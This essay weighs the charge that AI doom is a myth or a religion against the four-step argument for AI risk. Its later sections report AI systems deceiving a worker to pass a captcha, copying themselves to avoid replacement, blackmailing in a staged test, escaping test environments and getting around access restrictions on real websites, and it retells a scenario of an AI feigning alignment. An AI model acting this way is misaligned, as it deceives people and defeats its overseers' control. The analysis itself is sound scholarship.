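# The criticism that AI doom is a myth or a religion

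## The argument for AI doom and the charge that it is myth or religion

AI doom is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Philosophers and computer scientists have written books arguing for it, and some employees of the leading AI companies now say publicly that they believe it. Most objections concern how capable the systems will become or how hard they will be to control. Another objection is that the claim retells a very old story, either that of Prometheus and Frankenstein or the Christian end of the world with God left out, and deserves about as much belief as those stories do.

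That objection became hard to avoid in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left on 8 September after three years there and at its rival OpenAI. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies on X. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task.) Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

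Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of giving an AI the goals its makers want it to have), agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc also made clear that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, given the pressure of a race in which researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

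Hubinger did not explain how he reached his figure. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) relays a complaint that it came out of nowhere, which is fair if the figure is taken as a measurement. The figure is still evidence of how seriously some insiders take the claim, and Hubinger is not an outlier. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), part of a dispute between Pinker and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports that Alexander has put the odds of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, speaks of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

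Many of the replies were about history. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) ranked "the end of the world is nigh" among humanity's oldest catch cries. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, went back to 1014, when Archbishop Wulfstan of York preached that the world was nearing its end while Vikings were attacking England. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, called the scare the current version of a scenario that people used to get from the Terminator films. Others had a different complaint. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, relayed the view of climate campaigners that AI companies are already wrecking the earth with gas-fired data centres. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, observed that the claims were "nothing new", but he was referring to a book from 2014 and another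 from 2025. A warning can date from those books without dating back to Wulfstan, and the difference matters because the books contain an argument.

### The argument in four steps

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is more or less its thesis. Bostrom is a good deal less certain. These are the main statements of the case, and the skeleton is much the same in both:

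1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Training may give such systems goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps power and avoids shutdown.
4. Nobody could correct a capable enough system that had the wrong goals.

If all four hold, the people who first build such a system with the wrong goals permanently lose control of it, and humanity survives only if that happens to serve the system's goals.

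The premise about capability does not depend on a particular date. Bostrom adds that a system of roughly human ability might improve its own design, with each improvement speeding up the next, until it far surpassed people. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. The argument also works if capability grows more slowly, though people would then have more time to notice trouble. Coxon expects rapid growth, and wrote that there would "soon" be superhuman systems able to hack anything and to "acquire real power and resources".

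The premise about goals rests on how engineers make these systems. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the AI's outputs score well, rather than writing in a goal directly, and many different inner goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a comparison to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception. In Bostrom's best-known example, by contrast, the AI has exactly the goal somebody asked for, and the damage comes from pursuing it without limit. As Thelot (2026) retells it in *The AI Apocalypse*, a machine with the innocuous task of making paperclips might use up all the Earth's resources, including people.

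Philosophers call the premise about power and shutdown instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. Neither a machine for making paperclips nor a machine for curing cancer can do its work once switched off, and both could use more money and computers. This premise is the part of the argument that most resembles the stories about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) held that tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people "say more about us than they do about language models". That seems right about the films but is less clearly right about Bostrom's argument, which does not start from a will to survive. He derives the behaviour from how means relate to ends, so his reasoning would apply equally to a system with no fear of death. The weak spot is that the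 reasoning applies only to systems that pursue some goal steadily over a long period, and whether AI systems will do so is an open and largely empirical question.

The makers of a dangerous system might not turn it off in time, because a system that understood its own position would have reason to behave well for as long as they could still stop it. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, tells this as a story, which Pinker quotes with some incredulity. In one of its endings, a superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", cures most diseases, ends poverty, and in mid-2030 releases a dozen biological weapons because people have got in its way, with drones killing the survivors.

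Real events give at best partial support to the premise that correction would stop working at some higher level of AI capability. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents show that AI systems do things their makers did not intend and that containment can fail. But Fortune reported that both companies then paused some evaluations and began adding monitoring and guardrails, so correction still worked. No incident so far could settle whether it would still work with more capable systems.

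### Prometheus, Icarus, the Golem, Frankenstein

Critics trace the warning to two kinds of story. One is the hubris myth, in which people seek powers beyond their station and suffer for it. Prometheus steals fire from the gods for mortals, and Zeus chains him to a rock where an eagle eats his liver every day. Icarus flies too near the sun, which melts the wax in his wings, and he drowns. In a Jewish legend from Prague, a rabbi makes a golem out of clay to protect his community, and in many versions it runs amok until he removes the holy word that gives it life. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* (1818) *The Modern Prometheus*. Her scientist brings a creature to life, abandons it in horror, and loses nearly everyone he loves to its revenge.

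In all of these stories, a forecast doubles as a moral lesson. Icarus falls because he ignored his father, and an audience that feels he deserved it will not ask many questions about the mechanism. The comparison is therefore a serious criticism and not just a remark about style. If AI doom works on people in the same way, they may be accepting a prediction because it seems just that clever, arrogant men in California should be killed by the godlike AI they build. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Ball have both made versions of this charge.

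Coxon's posts do have that moral charge. Gambling is a vice, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. But the four premises do not mention anyone's character, and they would apply even to a humble, careful and public-spirited builder who lacked a method for setting an AI's goals. The plots also differ. Shelley's creature has a grievance, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine is not hostile to anyone. The rabbi of Prague can shut down his golem, but according to the argument, people could not shut down the AI.

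Some people who take AI risk seriously also admire the stories. In *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, Luzzi (2026) recommends Shelley's novel as a way to help people understand and deal with AI.

### The apocalypse

The other ancestor is religious eschatology, or teaching about the last things, such as the end of the world, judgement and salvation. Jewish and Christian versions tend to share a plot: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a judgement, and then a new world for the righteous. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot divides this plot into six stages and finds an AI counterpart for each. The right-hand column below lists those counterparts next to the four premises.

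| Stage | Thelot's AI counterpart | In the four-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled world | Flawed humans with imperfect bodies | Absent |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from mortal bodies | A forecast, but of disaster |
| Tribulation | Job losses and social upheaval | Absent |
| Survival at stake | Misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | The conclusion |
| Intervention | A technologist solves alignment | Absent; correction fails |
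| Utopia | Abundance, space travel, digital life | Absent |

The pattern of a Christian apocalypse fits the AI industry as a whole well, but it fits the warning of doom rather poorly. Much of the pattern comes from what the optimists promise. The four-step argument ends with everyone dead and has no equivalent of the new heaven and the new earth.

A critic can fairly answer that the people who make this argument often hold the rest of the creed as well. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, Farrell (2026) notes that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky therefore does envision a paradise, provided that somebody solves alignment first.

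The lopsided fit goes back to an essay on the technological singularity that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, published in March 1993. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, a 2012 online discussion with Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, the novelist Charles Stross traced the idea of the singularity further back, to Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge expected people to create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years and ordinary human history to end with it. He left open whether that would be delightful or awful. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell's 2023 article for The Economist, describes two responses to the essay. Yudkowsky took up the fear, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the hope and predicted a singularity in 2045, along with immortality.

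The mockery was first aimed at people who were hopeful about technology. In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes believers up to heaven, and "the rapture of the nerds" is a joke about people who expect computers to do the same for them. Writers often credit the phrase to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), though Shalizi (1999), in a review of the book titled *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, quotes it as "the Rapture for nerds". The novel's narrator aims it at the Outwarders, who have left their human bodies behind to live as machine minds. Some readers recognized themselves as the target, including the economist Robin Hanson (2000), who told a mailing list of fellow technology enthusiasts in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* that "people like us are clearly the bad guys".

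MacLeod probably did not invent the phrase. Cory Doctorow and Stross used it as the title of a joint novel in 2012, and Doctorow, in a note on their story in The Infinite Matrix (2006), admitted he had "nicked" it from MacLeod. But in the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues, Stross wrote that MacLeod says he got it somewhere else, though Stross could not remember where. The phrase is therefore probably older than MacLeod's novel, but who coined it and when are unknown.

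The target of the criticism has since changed. In a 2026 conversation with Gilman, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, used the phrase to cover both heaven and hell, the idea that AI will either make people immortal or kill them all, with "nothing in between". The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had already applied the religious comparison to people who warn about AI in a 2016 talk.

Scholars of religion have made the same comparison. Robert Geraci's paper "Apocalyptic AI" (2008) is the standard academic source, and critics of AI doom cite it freely. But Geraci was studying Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and he found in their books a "fantastic paradise", a phrase that Thelot quotes. Both men expected people to move their minds into machines and so outlive their bodies, which closely resembles Christian resurrection. They promised salvation far more than they warned of extinction.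 Critics who want to use Geraci against Bostrom or Hubinger have to show that the comparison still holds without the happy ending. It certainly still fits optimistic predictions like those Geraci studied. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, applies it to Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036, which Kahn likens to the biblical prophecy of swords beaten into ploughshares.

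### Three claims

People who call AI doom a myth or a religion may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them within a paragraph.

The mildest form of the charge is that the warning about AI doom resembles a myth. Admitting this hardly weakens the case made by the warning's defenders. Coxon told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

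A stronger claim is that people believe the warning because of the resemblance, which would need evidence about what causes the belief. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, comes close to making this claim in Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, where she says that the story "taps into our very primal fears". But she was explaining why Coxon's posts got so much coverage, and what made them spread may not be what convinced Coxon. There is also a case for the opposite effect. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, argued that people fear the greatest catastrophes too little because they can build things whose consequences they cannot imagine. He called this disparity the "Promethean gap", after the same myth that critics use to dismiss the warning. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*,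 applies his argument to loss of control over AI, which is hard to picture because it has no equivalent of the mushroom cloud.

The strongest claim is that the warning can therefore be dismissed. Thelot argues in a single sentence that because the stories are so alike, policymakers need to worry less about the warnings, which are interesting mainly for the "repressed ancient anxieties" behind them. Taken alone, that inference is open to the charge of genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. A record of similar warnings that had failed would strengthen the inference, and the essay points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious.

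## Critics who call AI doom an apocalyptic religion

Thelot's list of failed prophecies puts a number on an objection that Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, had made nearly ten years earlier. He made it in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk on his website, is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People" and is still the fullest and funniest case for treating AI doom as a religion.

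In one half of the talk, Cegłowski objects to Bostrom's argument on its merits. In the other, the "outside argument", he asks what sort of people believe it and what the belief does to them. The outside argument is meant to persuade even listeners who can find no flaw in Bostrom's reasoning.

### Cats, emus and brain surgery

Cegłowski gave eleven objections, most of them jokes with a serious point. Some are about capability. He said that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could have vastly more of it, and that a young mind needs years among people before it can do much. He also argued that capability belongs more to whole civilisations than to single minds, so Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island.

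His other arguments are about goals and power. He expected a complex mind to have complex motives, so the paperclip machine might well spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He gave the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who mostly played World of Warcraft. He also argued that intelligence may not be enough to get one's way. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s.

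The roommate is a good counterexample to the claim that every intelligent being seeks power. But AI companies want systems that finish the job, and they would discard one that behaved like the roommate. The cat example is less convincing now, because Cegłowski pictured an AI stuck on a server that would "have to talk to people to get what it wants", whereas the models that broke out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026 got into other computer systems directly. The emu example is weak because people have exterminated plenty of other species without trying to.

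One of Cegłowski's eleven objections, which he called "Slavic pessimism", on its own supports the case for AI doom. He argued that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of getting a superintelligence's values right on their only attempt. Yudkowsky would agree. The objection counts against AI doom only in combination with the ones about capability, which are meant to show that nobody will ever face the problem.

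### Can AI improve AI?

A lot therefore depends on capability, especially the self-improvement behind Bostrom's intelligence explosion. Cegłowski said that a trained neural network is opaque and has no part that anyone could repeatedly tweak to improve it, "short of retraining on even more data". He compared such self-improvement to a surgeon operating on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery. He did not deny that AI could ever be useful to AI researchers.

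AI now helps to improve AI in a more ordinary way, by doing the work of research staff. Anthropic opened its internal data to METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, and AI's own work is probably the main reason the faster pace continues. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The estimate is very uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

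Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten. Each step is a rough assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

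*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested more directly how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem. The best human attempt at each problem used, overall, 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

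Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with anything new. They had an AI label 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens the result as evidence for sceptics. The more serious limitation is that the researchers gave the models every problem ready-made, with a clear score to aim at, and nobody tested whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. When the researchers withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance.

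Other evidence suggests that models are weakest at this kind of judgement. On 20 November METR published a second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI for its own use, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

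The investor Ramez Naam doubts that the task lengths in METR's chart carry over to real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from the chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Cegłowski's narrow claim has therefore held up, since AI companies still improve their systems by training new ones. But it is much less reassuring than it was in 2016, because AI now does a good deal of the work of building the new ones. He also called AI risk "string theory for programmers", arguing that nobody could test it by experiment, but TasteVal experimentally tests one premise of the argument for AI risk.

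### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski begins his outside argument with a story. People in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years, and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". After an hour of questions, the person who opened the door cannot find a flaw in their case. Someone who takes the inside view, judging the arguments on their merits, would have to join, but someone who takes the outside view would notice the robes, the remote compound and the way the visitors speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult.

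The story's serious point is that failing to refute an argument is weak evidence for its conclusion, at least for people who know they are easily persuaded. Cegłowski counts himself among them. He took the idea from an essay by Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crank history after another and believed each until he read the rebuttal. Alexander is now among those who warn of extinction by AI, which is slightly awkward for Cegłowski.

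Cegłowski then lists what makes the belief in superintelligence a religion:

- The AI is all-powerful and all-knowing, and it is either benevolent or the Devil.
- The fate of the world is in the balance, so people have to act now.
- The movement needs money.
- It offers four routes to immortality. Medical nanotechnology might keep bodies young, or scanned brains might live on in computers. An AI might rebuild the dead from other people's memories and from records. Or, if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might restore a backup.

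Urgency and fundraising are poor evidence of religion, since a campaign for flood defences has both. The routes to immortality are much more distinctive of religion, but three of them require a friendly AI and the fourth requires no new AI at all, so they support the criticism of Kurzweil more than of Hubinger. The godlike being resembles a god only because the argument starts from a machine far more capable than people, and whether people can build one is an engineering question.

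Cegłowski also complained that AI alarmists get their results from "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities", meaning that trillions of future lives make even a remote danger seem overwhelming. That does not describe people like Hubinger, whose estimate of the probability is far from tiny and would be worrying even without counting trillions of future people.

The story of the robes has a further problem in 2026. Anyone who judges a belief by how its believers look has to change their answer when the believers look different, and the head of alignment science at a leading AI company does not look much like a robed cult member. Cegłowski could reply that the cult has recruited well. That may be true, but then the robes were never evidence against the belief, and he would need some other sign that it is false.

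### Substitute faiths

Later critics agree that AI doom is a religion but disagree about who belongs to it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the far future), coined the label TESCREAL with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven overlapping movements with a following in Silicon Valley. Torres argues that atheists invented a new faith because their lives "lacked the meaning, purpose and hope provided by traditional religion". Brennan quotes this line to attack it in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article for the magazine Asterisk.

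Torres makes the comparison to religion but still takes the danger seriously. Torres's Truthdig essay *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* describes technology leaders who believe that digital minds will inevitably replace humanity, and some who think that they should. The Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres ranks this creed with thermonuclear war as a threat to human existence, and wants people to stop it as urgently as they would a killer asteroid. This position is quite close to AI doom, but it holds the creed's believers responsible for the danger. Torres also criticizes Yudkowsky, quoting him as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity for superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, if there were no other way to get them.

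Thelot, by contrast, uses the comparison to argue that the warnings deserve lower priority. In the millenarian template described earlier, the superintelligence also corresponds to the Antichrist, who deceives people by seeming good. Thelot's best question is who would be saved, since uploaded minds and space colonies would be for people who can afford them. But the template is too broad to test whether a warning is false. Thelot allows a secular version of divine intervention, such as scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, so the template can fit sound warnings as well as mistaken ones.

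Kahn is concerned with the promises of abundance at least as much as the predictions of doom. He likens Musk's forecast of a world without money to a preacher asking followers to hand over their savings now because they will not need them in the millennium. He also finds a religion in Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether people live in a computer simulation. In the paper, the beings who run the simulation are like gods. They might reward or punish people after death, and might switch the simulation off at about the time humanity became like them.

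The parallel is clear, and Bostrom draws part of it himself. But his paper concludes only that at least one of three claims is true, one of which is that we live in a simulation. Someone can also reject the paper's whole argument and still accept every premise of the argument about AI.

Some critics direct the charge of religion almost entirely at the people selling AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asks why societies are betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs", mainly meaning the promise that superintelligence will solve everyone's problems. Andreessen, by contrast, uses "cult" for the people who warn about AI. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, tries to connect the two groups by describing the fear of AI as a disguised faith in technology.

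Brennan accepts part of this criticism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that the future will soon get very strange and that AI will determine how it goes. An outsider would notice the similarity, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But sharing a few premises doesn't mean sharing a creed, and plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. To the charge of substitute faith, Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and writes "I'm all for religion" if that is enough to make one.

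This argument works against the sentence Brennan quotes from Torres, because hope for a better world is far too common to define a religion. It works less well against Cegłowski and Kahn, who point to a godlike being and life after death. Brennan makes a stronger point in saying that the real disagreement is factual. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI may kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they believe about the meaning of life.

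### Two hundred failures

The comparison with religion becomes a much better argument once it is about reliability. Cegłowski and Thelot each supply part of that argument:

1. People have announced the end of the world more than 200 times.
2. Every time the date came, they were wrong.
3. Some of them had arguments that intelligent listeners could not refute.
4. AI doom is one more announcement of the same kind, so even a persuasive case for it should not move anyone far from the record.

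A standard way to turn such a record into a probability comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He proposed that after *s* hits in *n* trials, the chance of a hit next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule treats every possible hit rate as equally likely at the start, then averages over the rates, weighting each by how well it fits the record. After 0 hits in 200 predictions, the next prediction has a 1 in 202 chance of being a hit, or about 0.5%.

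Even if that figure is right, it is still cause for concern, because a 0.5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths. The argument itself could also justify a higher estimate. To get from 0.5% to Hubinger's 10%, a reader would need evidence about 22 times more likely if the warning is true than if it is false. The only way to find out whether the four premises and the experiments on AI research provide that much evidence is to take the inside view.

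The figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Laplace's rule gives the first prophet an even chance of being right, which is generous, and another common starting assumption (the Jeffreys prior) halves the answer to 0.25%. But the 200 predictions are not independent, since most come from the Abrahamic religions and many of the prophets drew on the same few books. If they amount to 20 separate attempts, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%.

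A bigger difficulty with judging AI doom by past cases is choosing the reference class, the set of cases to compare it with. AI doom might belong with doomsday sects, or equally with specialists' warnings about their own technology, which have a mixed record. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, correctly warned in 1945 that careless use of it would breed resistant bacteria. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some of their own experiments on recombinant DNA, and the disasters they feared never came. Nobody has a proper count of how many such warnings came true. If, purely for illustration, three out of ten had, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 3 chance of coming true.

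Neither reference class fits well. Coxon and Hubinger know far more about their subject than a sect leader knows about the Second Coming, but Fleming was not predicting extinction. Specialists' warnings are also hard to score, because people sometimes act on them and prevent the disaster. Cegłowski would say that the visitors in robes also have a brilliant explanation of why they are different. He has a point, because anyone free to choose the reference class can get almost any answer, but that applies equally to a critic who chooses the sects.

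### Survivors always count zero

Laplace's rule assumes that a correct prediction would show up in the record. This is a problem for predictions of human extinction, though not for ordinary forecasts, because if one of the 200 extinction predictions had come true, nobody would have survived to record it.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each face 200 real dangers in turn. If each danger has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, about 819 of the planets survive them all. If the chance is 2%, about 18 survive. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets see the same record of 200 dangers and no extinctions. On this view, they can't tell from that record how high the risk was.

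Philosophers disagree about whether that conclusion is right. Survival is about 46 times more likely at the lower risk than at the higher one, so someone who treats being alive as ordinary evidence will take it as a strong sign that the risk was low. Others reply that people could never have observed anything but survival.

Whoever is right about that, the objection only removes a reason to dismiss AI doom and gives no reason to expect it. It also applies only to events that would leave no witnesses. Many sects predicted things that people would have noticed, such as the arrival of a UFO or the return of Christ, and those failures count in full against the prophets. Nor does the objection cover every form of AI doom, since permanent disempowerment would leave people alive to record it.

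People can also check forecasts of AI progress afterwards, so these may be the fairest record to look at. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. Assessments of *AI 2027* are split so far. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam estimates that the original scenario overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, since an AI can greatly speed up a research team while still needing someone to check on it every few minutes.

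## Critics who call AI doom a Frankenstein story that hides present harms

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who fear AI have mistaken what kind of thing it is, so a better record of forecasts would not satisfy him. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he traces their fear to Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, and he wants governments to leave AI alone. Critics of the AI industry point to the same stories, but they want governments to do much more about data centres, surveillance and weapons, rather than extinction.

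Andreessen has money at stake. He is a co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). He returned to the theme that October in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he urged readers to get past their fear of "the myth of Prometheus" (Hagy, 2023, in Fortune).

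### A toaster with no ambitions

Andreessen is more sympathetic to the myths than most critics who cite them. He supposes that they evolved to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, since fire can burn down a city. But he objects that they leave out the benefits and stir up emotion in place of analysis. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "profound category error". He argues that animals evolved to struggle for survival, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In his view, it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

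This objection does not defeat the four-step argument, which only needs a machine that behaves as if it had a goal. Such a machine chooses actions that lead to some outcome and changes them when something gets in the way. It does not have to be alive or feel anything. A chess program is not alive, but it defends its queen, and an opponent who assumed it was not trying to win would soon lose. Malice is unnecessary too, as the paperclip machine shows.

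Andreessen himself expects AI to pursue goals when it is useful. He promises every child an "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" tutor that will help at each step of growing up, a goal that takes many years. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who wrote hostile notes on Andreessen's essay, called this a bait and switch because Andreessen gives AI every virtue when he is praising it but treats it as only code when somebody is worried. Jacobs was not defending the doomers, since he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

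Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a stronger version of the point about evolution on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argued that the urge to dominate is hardwired into social species and that people have little incentive to build it into machines. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to extract such arguments from nearly 500 episodes of the podcast. They concluded that the central question about existential risk is whether AI is an artifact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process they cannot fully foresee. Training has elements of both, so an AI could lack every animal drive and still have goals that nobody designed.

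### Staged experiments and real websites

People can observe whether AI systems act against their makers' wishes, but the most famous examples are weaker evidence than they sound. The April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine goes back to the transcripts of two of them. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often retold this as proof that AI can manipulate people. But researchers had told GPT-4 to hire somebody, given it a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and prompted it when it lost track of the task.

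In the other experiment, a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to a different server. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told an audience that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". Testers at Apollo Research had ordered the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email explaining that the firm was abandoning that aim, and how the chatbot might copy itself.

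The transcripts undermine the idea that these systems had spontaneously acquired a will to live. They weaken Bostrom's argument less, because it never relied on such a will. Apollo's testers gave the chatbot a goal about energy, not survival, and it preserved itself as a means to that goal, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But the instructions were extremely strong, so the experiment cannot show how often a chatbot with ordinary instructions would do the same. In the captcha case, GPT-4 made up the lie itself while carrying out an errand that people had planned.

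Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that the prediction itself rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence, since a person sent out for coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources to make sure of getting it. That is true of people, who have many other goals and know roughly how much a coffee matters, but the dispute is about whether training gives AI the same sense of proportion. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that self-preservation cannot be just a subgoal. In his view, a machine could care about surviving only if it had something like a body that fell apart unless the machine maintained it. Such a machine would be less useful, because it might refuse work to avoid overheating. He may be right about caring, but a system can avoid shutdown without caring about it. Mitchell also warned that AI systems with access to a bank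 account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

The old stories may even be part of the cause. In another staged test, Claude resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. On this account Claude was acting out a script that people had written, which supports the critics, but the blackmail would still harm its victim. Anthropic says newer models no longer do it, so correction worked, at least at this level of capability.

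*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes incidents involving real websites. The company sorts them into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around restrictions on access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, described in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a small Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area".

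This is hard to reconcile with the toaster comparison. At least two of the four groups of incidents consist of Claude meeting a restriction and finding a way past it, which is goal-directed behaviour in the sense the argument requires. But none of the four consists of Claude resisting shutdown or gathering lasting power. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and the incidents as much less severe than the ones it disclosed in July and September. The incidents also don't show whether more capable systems would pursue a goal for months against their makers' efforts to stop them.

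### What would prove it wrong?

Andreessen has another objection, which is that AI doom is not science. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" he asks, and how would anyone know that they were entering a danger zone? Koçak and colleagues reconstructed his reasoning from his podcast interview rather than the essay, adding some steps that he left unspoken. Slightly condensed, it runs:

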